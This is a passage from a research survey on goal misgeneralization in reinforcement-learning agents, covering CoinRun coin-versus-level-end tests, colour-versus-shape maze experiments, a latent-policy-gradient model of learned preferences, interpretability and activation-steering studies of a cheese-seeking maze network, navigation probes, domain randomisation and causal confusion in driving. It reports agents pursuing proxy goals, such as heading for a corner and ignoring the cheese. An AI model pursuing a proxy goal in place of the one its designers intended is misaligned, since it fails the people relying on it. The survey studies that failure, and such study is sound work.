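Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure in *CoinRun* by randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels, and randomising more levels reduced it further. Shah and colleagues instead varied the coin's position within a region at the right-hand end of the level. When this region covered the last 20% of the level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere, even far from where any had appeared in training. Separating the cues slightly in many levels can therefore work as well as separating them widely in a few.

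These percentages don't carry over to other tasks. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why rare levels that separate a proxy from the intended goal may not be enough to stop an agent from learning the proxy. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and a share $\alpha$ of training levels separates the two. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in all the other levels, so it loses at most $\alpha$ in average return. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training that only gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average return can end with this policy.

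With ordinary training, agents in three grid-world tasks learned the wrong goal unless enough levels separated the cues. The threshold was about 10% of levels in a maze where a mouse seeks cheese that is usually in one corner, and in a version of *Keys and Chests*. In a third task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, 1% was enough.

Their remedy is to choose training levels by *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return in a level and the agent's own. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret in levels where the proxy fails, so it trains on those more often. In the corner maze, every regret-based method they tried worked when only 1% of the original levels separated the cues.

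Regret is hard to measure because it requires knowing the best achievable return. One method, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to levels with high regret. With an exact solver to compute the best return, ACCEL worked in all three tasks at every nonzero proportion tested of levels where the cues separate, down to 1 in 100,000. When it instead estimated the best return from the highest score so far, it did worse than ordinary training in *Keys and Chests*. All these methods also assume that the designer can generate levels where the cues separate, and that the reward is correct in those levels.

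Armstrong and colleagues tried to retrain the agent without reward information from the new levels. Their proprietary algorithm, ACE, collected images from 50 *CoinRun* levels with moved coins and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then looked at an example of each and chose the correct one. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels, compared with 59.1% for the standard agent. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, which required no human choice, got it in 65.4%.

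### A yellow gem or a red line

The *CoinRun* test separates an object from a position. Langosco and colleagues also tested two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. The agent went to the gem 89% of the time over 102 episodes, not counting those where it had to cross the red line to reach it. It seemed to have learned to pursue the colour rather than the shape.

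In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 pixels a side to 64 before the agent receives it. In a sample of 100 levels, this erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. If the two objects vanish independently, an agent that has no preference and goes to whichever object is visible would reach the gem first in about 65% of episodes. The 89% figure still suggests a preference for the gem, but a weaker one than it first seems.

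They therefore built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, pure colours and no dead ends. Training an agent took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train more than 1,000. They trained the first 100 to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which set both the initial weights and the training levels. They then tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly favoured the gem, as in the original study, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem.

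The proposed explanation is based on how computers store colour. Each pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, and pure yellow is full red and full green with no blue. An agent can therefore learn to find a yellow line from the red numbers alone, the green numbers alone, or both. If it relies on red, it can't detect a green line on a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. If it relies on green, it can detect both objects and tends to choose the line, which has the shape it was trained to find. An agent that seems to prefer yellow may therefore be unable to detect the green line.

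To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on black backgrounds and measured how often each chose a green line over a red one. This preference should indicate which channel the agent uses. It explained 56% of the variation in how often the agents chose a yellow gem over a red line, which is a fairly strong relationship but leaves a lot unexplained. For example, one agent chose a green line over a red line and a red line over a yellow gem, so shape seems to have affected its choices as well.

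Another result doesn't fit the explanation so well. When 100 agents trained to reach a red line on a black background, only the red channel contained the target. The researchers expected all the agents to generalise in the same way, but they split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers couldn't explain why. In other tests, these agents seemed to avoid green and blue lines, possibly treating them as walls. Some may have avoided the yellow line because of its green component, and testing them with a yellow gem would help to check this.

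In a further group of 512 agents, all trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. A preference seen in one agent may not appear in another trained the same way with a different seed, and testing a handful of agents will usually miss a pattern that occurs once in 500.

### Predicting preferences from an agent's training history

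In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) ask whether one can predict such preferences from training alone. Their agents move through random 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents were trained on a single target, and others were trained on one target and then a second.

Three colours and four shapes make 12 possible targets, and one agent trained on each. Copies of these 12 agents then trained on each of the eight red or black targets, which added 96 agents with two stages of training. Another 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in the maze during at least part of their training, for a total of 298. Brown and Young tested every agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which included a colour and two shapes never used for targets. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes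 and recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps.

Training does not determine how an agent should choose between two unfamiliar objects, so the researchers tested whether the choices were consistent. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as depending only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice 89.7% of the time. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, even though the reward gave no basis for most of them.

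Shape usually influenced these preferences more than colour, the opposite of the result with yellow lines and gems. But this depended on the target. An agent trained on a red cross favoured crosses over red objects, while one trained on a red diamond favoured red objects over diamonds. Black, the colour of the walls, had the least influence.

Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still pursued blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent's preference for that feature grew stronger, and it learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross had a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

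### How latent policy gradients work

Brown and Young's method, *latent policy gradients*, simulates training with ten numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million weights. A list $\phi$ records which of the ten colours and shapes an object has. The object's value is

$$v=\phi\cdot Sw$$

where $w$ contains the ten numbers that change during the simulated training, and $S$ is a fixed table that sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much one feature affects another. Reaching neither object has a value of zero. The predicted probability of choosing object $a$ over object $b$ and over neither is then

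$$P(a)=\frac{e^{v_a}}{1+e^{v_a}+e^{v_b}}$$

The simulation takes 100 small steps for each stage of training. Each step changes $w$ in the direction that most increases

$$J=P(\text{goal})+\tau\,h\big(P(\text{goal})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the entropy, which is highest when the agent is equally likely to succeed or fail. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfectly reliable, and $\tau$ sets the strength of this effect. The second stage starts from the $w$ that the first stage produced. An outer loop runs this simulation for many agents and adjusts $S$, $\tau$ and the starting value of $w$ until the predicted choices match the measured ones as closely as possible. All 298 agents share these settings, which total 57 numbers.

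If there is no worthless object, the learning stops when the target's value reaches $1/\tau$. Brown and Young's fitted value of $\tau$ is about 0.7, so the target's value settles near 1.4, which corresponds to reaching it about 80% of the time. Starting from $w_0$, the result is

$$w=w_0+\frac{1/\tau-\phi\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi\rVert^2}\,S^{\top}\phi$$

The numerator is the difference between the final value and the object's current value. Suppose that all features are equally easy to learn, don't affect one another and start at zero. Training on a red diamond then gives red and diamond values of 0.7 each. If the next target is a red cross, it already has a value of 0.7 because it is red. The remaining 0.7 is split equally between its two features, so red rises to 1.05 and cross only to 0.35. Diamond stays at 0.7, so the agent would still favour a diamond over a cross of the same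 colour. If the agent had trained only on the red cross, cross would have reached 0.7. The formula therefore reproduces the persistence of old preferences and the weaker learning of new ones.

The fitted table also explains why a red cross and a red diamond led to different preferences. The diagonal entries of $SS^{\top}$, which measures how strongly training on one feature affects another, are 8.9 for cross, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Cross is therefore easier to learn than red, and red easier than diamond.

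### How accurate the predictions are

The table compares the method with simpler versions of it. The error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the measured frequencies. The last column shows the hardest test, in which the researchers fitted the settings only to agents trained in one stage and then predicted the behaviour of agents trained in two.

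| Method | Error, all agents | More frequent choice predicted | Error, one stage to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 | 87.7% | 0.185 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.153 | 87.1% | 0.202 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.204 | 77.3% | 0.264 |
| Equal probability for every outcome | 0.368 | – | 0.378 |

Holding back a quarter of the training histories raised the first error only slightly, to 0.153. Even fitting feature values directly to each agent's behaviour lowers the error only to 0.125. Brown and Young therefore achieve about 89% of the improvement over equal probabilities that is possible when an object's value is the sum of its features' values.

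Accuracy falls from 87.7% to 79.0% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object are excluded and the other two frequencies are rescaled. Rescaling can't change which object the agent reached more often. The drop presumably comes from pairs where the agent rarely reached either object, because rescaling turns a difference of a few episodes into a large one, so these pairs no longer count as near-ties.

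The method is weakest at accounting for training order. Swapping the order of two targets that share a feature can change an agent's preferences considerably, yet ignoring order barely increases the error across all agents. Brown and Young conclude that order accounts for a fairly small part of the variation and that their model may not fully capture its effect.

Another limitation is that adding up feature values ignores how the features combine. Giving each agent a separate value for every object reduced the lowest possible error from 0.125 to 0.092, so some preferences depend on particular combinations of colour and shape. A target whose meaning depends on its surroundings would probably be even harder to describe by adding up feature values.

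Each agent also trained with only one seed. Brown and Young argue that the many similar training histories partly make up for this. Their argument is reasonable for averages, such as the strength of shape over colour, but less convincing for individual agents, because preferences in the yellow-line experiments varied so much between seeds. Some of the remaining error may be variation that no method could predict from the training history, and repeating a few histories with 100 seeds each would show how much.

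All the agents used the same algorithm and type of network, in the same kind of maze. The table $S$ has a row for each colour and shape, so the method can't predict anything about a new feature until someone has measured how agents respond to it. In *CoinRun*, a researcher would have had to include "far right" as a feature before the method could predict that the agent would run past the coin. The ten numbers summarise behaviour, and Brown and Young did not look for them inside the networks.

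## Inside a maze-solving network that ignores its target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for an agent's goals inside its network. They used networks from Langosco and colleagues, who had trained 15 of them to guide a mouse through random mazes to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in a square region at the top right of the maze, which was 1 to 15 squares wide, depending on the network. Mini and colleagues mainly studied the network trained with a 5-by-5 region. When the cheese is outside that region in a new maze, this agent sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

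The network has 15 convolutional layers and about 3.5 million weights. Its input is an image of the whole maze, so the cheese is always in view.

### When the agent reaches the cheese

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. The routes to the cheese and to the corner usually start out the same and split at what Mini and colleagues call the decision square. They ran the agent in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the training region. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these.

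They then tried to predict from the maze whether the agent would reach the cheese. Of 11 measurements, three had a stable effect: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two. The larger each one was, the less likely the agent was to reach the cheese. A logistic regression on these three predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". This removes a bit more than a third of the errors, which shows that the choice depends at least partly on the maze.

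Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent pursues several goals and that the context determines which. They also think that cheese attracts the agent more when it looks close, even if walls make the route long. The evidence for this second idea is weak. Leaving out the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese lowers the accuracy only to 81.7%. Across 13 of the networks, including this one, that distance had no effect in three and a slightly positive effect in one.

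The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most, as the regression's accuracy falls to 75.9% without it. Some of this effect may be accidental, since an agent heading for the corner will end up near any cheese close to the corner. The regression predicts whether the agent ever reached the cheese, not which way it turned at the decision square.

### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to the maze. Mini and colleagues looked through them and found 11 in which a patch of positive activation marks the cheese's position and moves when the cheese moves.

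To test whether the agent uses these channels, the researchers replaced their activations with ones from a different maze. If the channels matter only because they encode the cheese's position, activations from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing, while activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere should make the agent act as if the cheese were there. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most probable action at the decision square in 40% of cases when the cheese was elsewhere, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

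The 11% shows that the channels also carry other information. A second test, with randomly chosen channels as a control, suggests that this information is quite important. The test measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square of 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
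| 11 randomly selected channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the position of the cheese matters only for the cheese-tracking channels, but 70% of their effect remains when the cheese is in the same place. Mini and colleagues say these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if their hypothesis were entirely accurate. They suggest they may have picked channels that strongly influence the agent's actions in general, which is hard to rule out because they chose the channels by eye.

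### Steering with one activation

The researchers also edited the channels directly. They set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5 and left the other 32,767 activations in the layer unchanged. The mouse often went to the part of the maze that matched the edited activation's position and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this works, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed

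$$P_{\text{path}}=\Big(\prod_{i=0}^{n-1}\pi(a_i\mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

where $a_0,\dots,a_{n-1}$ are the $n$ actions on the direct route to the target and $\pi(a_i\mid s_i)$ is the probability that the agent takes each one. Taking the $n$th root makes short and long routes comparable. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average was 0.647 for the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 for a smaller edit to all 11 channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers didn't find.

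These averages don't show how often the mouse reaches the target. Suppose a route has 20 steps, and the mouse is certain to take 19 of them but makes the one crucial turn only 1% of the time. The score is then $0.01^{1/20}\approx0.79$, although the mouse almost never gets there. The score is still useful for comparing edits on the same squares. It also shows that targets far from the route to the top-right corner are harder to reach, so the edit competes with the mouse's tendency to go to that corner rather than replacing it.

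Another kind of edit uses the difference between two runs of the network. The *cheese vector* is the layer's activations for a maze with cheese minus its activations for the same maze without cheese. When the researchers subtracted this vector at every step, the agent became much less likely to turn towards the cheese, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner by opening a path to the extreme corner and recording how the activations changed. Adding this vector drew the agent towards the corner, but subtracting it didn't weaken the agent's existing tendency to go there.

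Mini and colleagues describe their findings as goal representations and even "goal-motivation circuits". These edits don't provide enough support for claims about motivation, because the channels may only encode where the cheese is.

 

The cheese vector behaves much like a record of where the cheese is. Subtracting it often has the same effect as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze works in another only if the cheese is within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector didn't make the agent more eager to reach the cheese, as it probably would have if the vector represented how strongly the agent is drawn to cheese.

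### Seeing the cheese and going to the corner

The channels track the cheese around the maze, including in places where the agent often fails to go. The edited agent also sometimes ignores the position written into channel 55, just as the normal agent sometimes ignores real cheese. The position of the cheese therefore probably reaches the middle of the network, but something else has more influence on where the agent goes. It is unlikely that the agent fails because it can't see the cheese. A more direct test would compare the 11 channels in mazes where the agent reached the cheese and mazes where it didn't.

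Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, looked at activations in the early layers of a maze network from the same study. They found channels for walls, paths and the mouse, but none for the cheese, and suggest that the network may ignore the cheese because its position varied so little in training. This seems to conflict with the cheese-tracking channels described above, but failing to spot a channel is weaker evidence than changing one and seeing the mouse change course. They inspected the channels by eye, in a few mazes, and the cheese-tracking channels may form slightly later in the network.

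Their behavioural tests are more informative about the corner. With no cheese in the maze, the agent moved up with a probability of more than 80%. In a maze where it could go up or take a step left towards the corner, it went left with a probability of 96%, so it isn't just following a rule to go up. Trim and Grayston also wondered whether the agent uses the corner as a stopping point on the way to the cheese, but when they started it in the corner, it moved towards the cheese less than 10% of the time.

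The corner's influence is easier to see near the end of the network. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a student project on the network that Mini and colleagues studied, compares two mazes that differ by a single wall. The mouse has to go up to reach the cheese in one maze and right in the other. Several channels in the last convolutional layer responded very differently to the two mazes, and each seemed to represent a direction.

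Channel 73, for example, seems to signal "go right". The student examined mazes where this channel was highly active when the mouse was at the decision square. When the cheese was in its training region, it lay to the right in 98% of these mazes. When the cheese was elsewhere, it lay to the right in only 33%, and in the rest, going right led to the corner. The mouse went right 98% of the time in both groups. The final layers therefore responded to the signal as they had in training, even though it usually pointed to the corner when the cheese was elsewhere. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the decision square tends to be closer to the cheese when the cheese is in its training region.

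The student also set channel 121, which means "go up", to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner. The agent's success rate rose from 40% to 52%, which shows that the channel pushes the mouse upwards. But the edit isn't a general fix, because a mouse that starts at the bottom left rarely needs to go up to reach the bottom right. The same edit would probably lower the success rate in mazes where the cheese is at the top.

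We still don't know why these channels become active on the way to the corner. Mini and colleagues found channels that track the cheese but none that track the corner, and the student project starts at a layer where the two influences are already combined. An explanation of the failure would have to cover the layers in between.

### Agents with several targets

Other networks may not have a separate set of channels for each target. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent that plays *Heist*, another Procgen game. The agent collects up to three keys in a fixed order (blue, green, red), opens the matching locks and takes a gem.

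The researchers replayed the same walk through a maze four times, each with a different object at the end. Mostly the same channels were active each time, and their activations rose and fell in similar ways but at different overall levels. The researchers then built a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms. With its activations unchanged, the agent took the blue key first in 93% of trials. When the researchers added 4.8 to every activation in one layer, it took the green key first in 94%. When they subtracted 5.8 instead, it took the red key first in 52%.

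They also trained sparse autoencoders on two layers to see whether the shared channels contained separate features for each object. They found none. Instead, single features could steer the agent to several different objects, just as single channels could.

Most of the successful single-channel edits needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that such edits can switch on pathways the network doesn't normally use, and that the resulting behaviour can misleadingly confirm a hypothesis. The same risk applies to the value of 5.5 in channel 55, which Mini and colleagues chose by trying different values on one maze. Replacing activations with real ones from another maze reduces this risk. The best evidence from *Heist* comes from an edit within the normal range. When the researchers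 set the activations for three arms of the maze to zero, the agent went to the remaining arm every time.

Researchers have also used probes to decide what to edit. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes probes trained to read an agent's plans from its internal state. The researchers then edited that state by adding the directions the probes had learned. The agent formed worse plans and carried them out, so its plans affect what it does. Spies, Edwards and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis to reach a similar conclusion about transformers in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*.

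Sometimes an agent does seem to fail because its internal map is wrong. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-OSS-20B text mazes and trained a probe to reconstruct each maze from the model's activations. The reconstructed mazes were blurry but usually placed the goal within two squares of its true position. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze.

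This figure probably overstates how many errors come from a bad map, because the probe also makes mistakes. Averaged over the five maze sizes, 86.9% of the model's moves were optimal in the true maze and only 82.5% in the reconstructed one. If the reconstruction matched the map the model acts on, more of the moves should be optimal in the reconstruction than in the true maze. Replacing activations was also inconclusive, because it changed the model's actions only when the researchers did it in all layers at once.

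### What indoor navigation agents encode

The mazes are simple drawings seen from above. *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) instead studied agents that move through simulated furnished rooms and see them through a camera. Some agents had to find a type of object, such as a bowl, and others had to reach a given position. Each agent's memory was a recurrent layer of 512 units.

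The researchers moved every agent along the same routes, which a person had chosen to include collisions and repeat visits, and trained probes on the recurrent layer. They did the same with untrained networks as a control. In the better of the two object-finding agents, which succeeded in 45.8% of episodes, the probes could predict with some accuracy whether the space ahead was free, whether the target was visible and whether the agent had been there before. Probes on the untrained networks were less accurate.

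For the agents that had to reach a position, probes could predict which nearby spots were free even from the untrained networks used as a control. A successful probe therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent learned this in training. The probes worked on untrained networks largely because these agents also receive the distance and direction to the target as input. If the distance has just changed, for instance, the agent must have moved, so the space behind it is free.

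Dwivedi and colleagues then disabled units by fixing them at their average values. In the object-finding agent, disabling the ten units most informative about whether the target was visible made its routes much less efficient, while disabling 50 random units had little effect. Disabling the units that encoded free space did less damage than disabling the target units, and the success rate rose, perhaps because the agent explored more. The agent seems to make little use of information about free space, unless other units also encode it.

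Two studies from 2025 connect such information to performance. In *What does really matter in image goal navigation?*, Monaci, Weinzaepfel and Wolf (2025) trained agents to find the place where a photograph was taken. Agents tended to navigate better when a probe could recover the goal's position and direction more accurately from their activations, but this is only a correlation. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) reports an intervention on a maze agent that sees only the 3-by-3 block of squares around it. The agent's memory encodes directions, distances and obstacles, and disturbing the important parts of that memory halved its success rate.

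Current indoor agents are often built on large vision-language models and follow written directions such as "go up the stairs". In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) examined four of these agents, which had reported success rates of about 54% to 65% on a standard benchmark. The researchers marked the relevant parts of the image at 200 decision points, then blurred different regions and measured how much the planned path changed. Depending on the model, 48% to 66% of the most influential 1% of pixels fell inside the marked areas.

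Makowski and colleagues conclude that the models are about as sensitive to irrelevant things as to relevant ones. This may be too harsh, because a random heatmap would score only as high as the marked share of the image. For the best model, 36% of the more influential half of the pixels were marked. If the share was no higher in the less influential half, the marked areas covered between 18% and 36% of the image, and the model's score of 66% was about two to four times that of a random heatmap. People can also mark the wrong things, as the yellow line in Duckietown showed.

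They also point out that a navigation model may fail even though it encodes the information it needs, in which case changing its activations could help without retraining. They computed vectors for certain behaviours from the models' activations, and adding these vectors during navigation in unfamiliar real-world settings improved performance. This fits the idea that the models had the information but didn't use it. However, a vector that encourages a generally useful behaviour could also help a model that had misread the scene. Probing for the relevant landmark in episodes that succeeded only with the added vectors would help distinguish these two explanations.

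## Robot arms and driving policies under controlled changes of scene

A robot can practise a movement millions of times in a simulator, but simulated images never look quite like those from a real camera. *Domain randomisation*, a common way to prepare for this difference, randomly changes colours, textures or other properties of the simulated scene during training, in the hope that the real world will look like one more variation.

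Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, tested how domain randomisation affects agents. Their simulated robot arms had to reach a red ball using 64 by 64 pixel images from one camera. The Fetch arm could move its gripper directly, and its ball lay on a table. The Jaco arm had a harder task, which was to reach a ball in mid-air by controlling the speed of six joints. For half the agents, every surface except the ball changed colour and texture at every step. Half of each group also received readings from the arm's joints.

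The researchers trained five agents of each of the eight kinds, then changed one thing at a time. The table shows how often the agents with joint readings reached the ball within 20 steps.

| Change | Fetch, plain training | Fetch, randomised | Jaco, plain training | Jaco, randomised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
| Yellow ball added | 87.5% | 99.5% | 45.1% | 98.7% |
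| Red cube added | 24.3% | 96.3% | 25.8% | 97.0% |
| Light dimmed | 32.5% | 98.3% | 58.7% | 44.2% |
| Random noise in the image | 98.8% | 97.0% | 47.8% | 89.6% |
| Reflective table or floor | 57.0% | 98.5% | 61.8% | 94.6% |
| Camera moved 20 cm | 0.0% | 15.3% | 39.9% | 35.6% |
| Arm invisible | 0.0% | 2.3% | 0.1% | 91.6% |

The plain Jaco agents had apparently learned to reach for anything large and red. A red cube misled them, and so did a yellow ball, since yellow pixels are partly red. With a blue ball, they still succeeded 91.4% of the time.

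Randomisation helped with added objects and even with reflections, which never occurred in training. But no agent performed well when the camera was moved, and the randomised Jaco agents did worse in dim light than those trained without randomisation. Dai and colleagues point out that their training never changed the arm's position or the light on the ball.

The red cube results may also overstate the agents' performance. When the researchers tested the best agent of each kind with the cube in nine different positions, the randomised agents with joint readings reached the ball only 49% (Fetch) and 46% (Jaco) of the time. Success varied little between positions, so the researchers conclude that position hardly matters. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the 96% and 97% in the table, unless the cube's original position was unusually harmless.

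Randomisation can create a new weakness. Jaco agents trained with randomisation but without joint readings did almost perfectly in randomised scenes, but reached the ball only 65% of the time in the simulator's plain default scene. They seem to have overfitted to the random colours, even though the plain scene should be a special case of the randomised ones.

### What the maps and activations showed

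Dai and colleagues tried three kinds of saliency map: Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and occlusion, a form of perturbation saliency that covers one patch at a time. Occlusion gave the clearest maps, though they judged this by eye. They first blurred each patch, but some agents seemed to mistake the blurred spot for the ball. Filling the patch from an average of many frames worked better.

Even the improved maps did not reliably show which agents the red cube would mislead. Among the plain Jaco agents, the map highlighted the cube strongly for the agent without joint readings and barely for the agent with them, yet success rates for both kinds fell by more than 70 percentage points. The maps came from the best agent of each kind and the success rates from all five, but the best agents also did about equally badly with the cube in nine positions (18% and 20% success), so this difference doesn't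 explain the mismatch.

Measurements inside the networks were more informative about what randomisation does. Each network has a recurrent layer, which carries information from one frame to the next. When the researchers fixed this layer's state at its average value, success rates fell by at most 8 percentage points for the plain agents and by 16 to 33 for the randomised agents. An agent whose surroundings change colour at every step probably gains more from combining several frames.

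They also measured how thoroughly the activations from different test conditions mix. If $x_n$ is the network's activation for one image and $y_n$ is the condition that the image came from, the *entanglement* score is the average over $n$ of

$$\log\frac{\sum_{b\neq n}e^{-\lVert x_n-x_b\rVert^2/T}}{\sum_{a\neq n,\;y_a=y_n}e^{-\lVert x_n-x_a\rVert^2/T}}$$

where $T$ sets how quickly the influence of distant points fades. If all of a point's near neighbours come from its own condition, the ratio is 1 and the score is zero. If two equally common conditions mix completely, the ratio is about 2 and the score about 0.69. For Jaco agents with joint readings, randomisation raised the score in the recurrent layer from 0.66 to 1.37. The later activations of these agents therefore depended less on how the scene looked, which fits their better results. The researchers first flattened the activations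 to two dimensions, however, and this can distort distances.

Interpreting networks by eye can be misleading. In a randomised Jaco agent, switching off one filter lowered the success rate from 81% to 72%, even though the filter had looked dead because the picture meant to show what it responds to was almost black.

### Driving under one, two or three changes

In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) tested driving policies in a similar way. They varied five factors: the scene (rural or urban), the season, the weather, the time of day, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. They used the VISTA simulator, which builds its scenes from recordings of real drives. An episode lasts 200 steps, or just under seven seconds, and counts as a success unless a failure such as a collision or lane departure ends it early.

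The policies in the table were trained on rural roads with cars, on dry summer days. Three used features from DINO, CLIP or BLIP-2, which are large image encoders pretrained on huge image collections and kept frozen here. The others learned only from the driving images.

| Policy | No change | One change | Two changes | Three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 100% | 40.9% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
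| Vision transformer | 100% | 63.3% | 56.3% | 49.4% |
| Vision transformer, 16 frames | 61.0% | 60.5% | 46.3% | 36.9% |
| Transformer on DINO features | – | 86.2% | 81.9% | 85.3% |
| Transformer on CLIP features | – | 86.9% | 84.8% | 89.2% |
| Transformer on BLIP-2 features | 100% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 89.8% |

The pretrained encoders made a large difference, but the best one, BLIP-2, is too slow to drive with. It took about 2.4 seconds per image, while a camera at 30 frames per second delivers one every 33 milliseconds. The plain vision transformer took 17 milliseconds.

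Averaged over policies, moving from rural to urban roads reduced the success rate by about 31% of its original value, as did moving from day to night. Replacing cars with animals reduced it by 10%, and rain by 7%. The effects of combined changes were not additive. Urban roads at night reduced the success rate by 29%, slightly less than either change alone, while changing both spring to summer and day to night reduced it by 81%.

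Mallak and Maalouf suggest that city lighting at night may restore edges that help the policy, but this can't fully explain the results. With BLIP-2 features, the success rate on urban roads was 60.6% on dry days, 84.8% on dry nights, and 80.7% on rainy days, when street lighting should matter little. Since the scenes come from real recordings, each condition probably has its own stretches of road, and those recorded on dry days in the city may have been harder. If so, the tests changed the road as well as the named factor.

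The comparisons between seasons have a related problem, because the training sets differed in size as well as season. The largest drop for a single change, 85%, was from autumn to spring. This change requires a policy trained in autumn, and the one that Mallak and Maalouf describe learned from a single recording, while the policies in the table learned from 14. They also report that going from 5 to 14 recordings raised average success in changed conditions by 11.8 percentage points, but the smaller set was from spring and the larger one from summer. When both sets were from summer, the gain was 4.8 points, from 52.4% to 57.2%.

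Making the training data more varied by adding recordings of rural nights to those of rural days raised the BLIP-2 policy's success on dry urban days from 60.6% to 70.1%, although none of the recordings showed urban roads.

The transformer that received 16 frames completed only 61% of episodes in the conditions it had trained on, while the version that received one frame completed all of them. This is puzzling because extra frames show how things are moving, which should help a driver.

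### The brake light on the dashboard

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) that access to more information can make an imitator worse. In their example, two driving policies learn from the same demonstrations. One receives the whole view from the driver's seat, including a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other receives the same view with the dashboard hidden, so it has to learn when to brake from the road.

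A policy that relies on the light makes almost no errors in training. If an hour of driving contains 36,000 frames and the driver brakes 20 times, a policy that copies the light is wrong on 40 frames, or about 0.1%. It errs on the first frame of each braking period, when the light is still off, and on the first frame afterwards, when the light is still on. When the policy drives the car itself, it never brakes, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

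The light is an effect of braking, but imitation learning is not designed to distinguish causes from effects. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the hazard on the road as a hidden common cause of both the expert's braking and the light. Once the policy is driving, a hazard turns on the light only if the policy responds to the hazard itself.

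De Haan and colleagues propose intervening to fix this, either by letting the policy act or by asking an expert what to do in chosen situations. Both methods can show which inputs determine the right action. They found the problem in several simulated control tasks and in realistic driving settings.

Causal confusion remains unsolved. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists several versions. A driving policy that receives the car's speed may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and one that receives past observations may learn to repeat its previous action, which researchers call the copycat problem. Each version has so far needed its own fix, and nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another. Asking the expert for correct actions during training, as in DAgger, is more general but takes much more of the expert's time. Some researchers blame a distribution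 shift caused by the policy's own actions rather than confusion about causes. The two explanations are compatible here, because braking whenever the brake light is on does no harm until the policy's own braking controls the light.

A copycat problem could explain the poor results of the 16-frame transformer, since earlier frames reveal how the car has been steering. The transformer could also be harder to train. Keeping the final frame but replacing the earlier ones with frames from a car that had been steering differently would show how strongly the past influences the policy's steering.

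### Generating situations that expose a weakness

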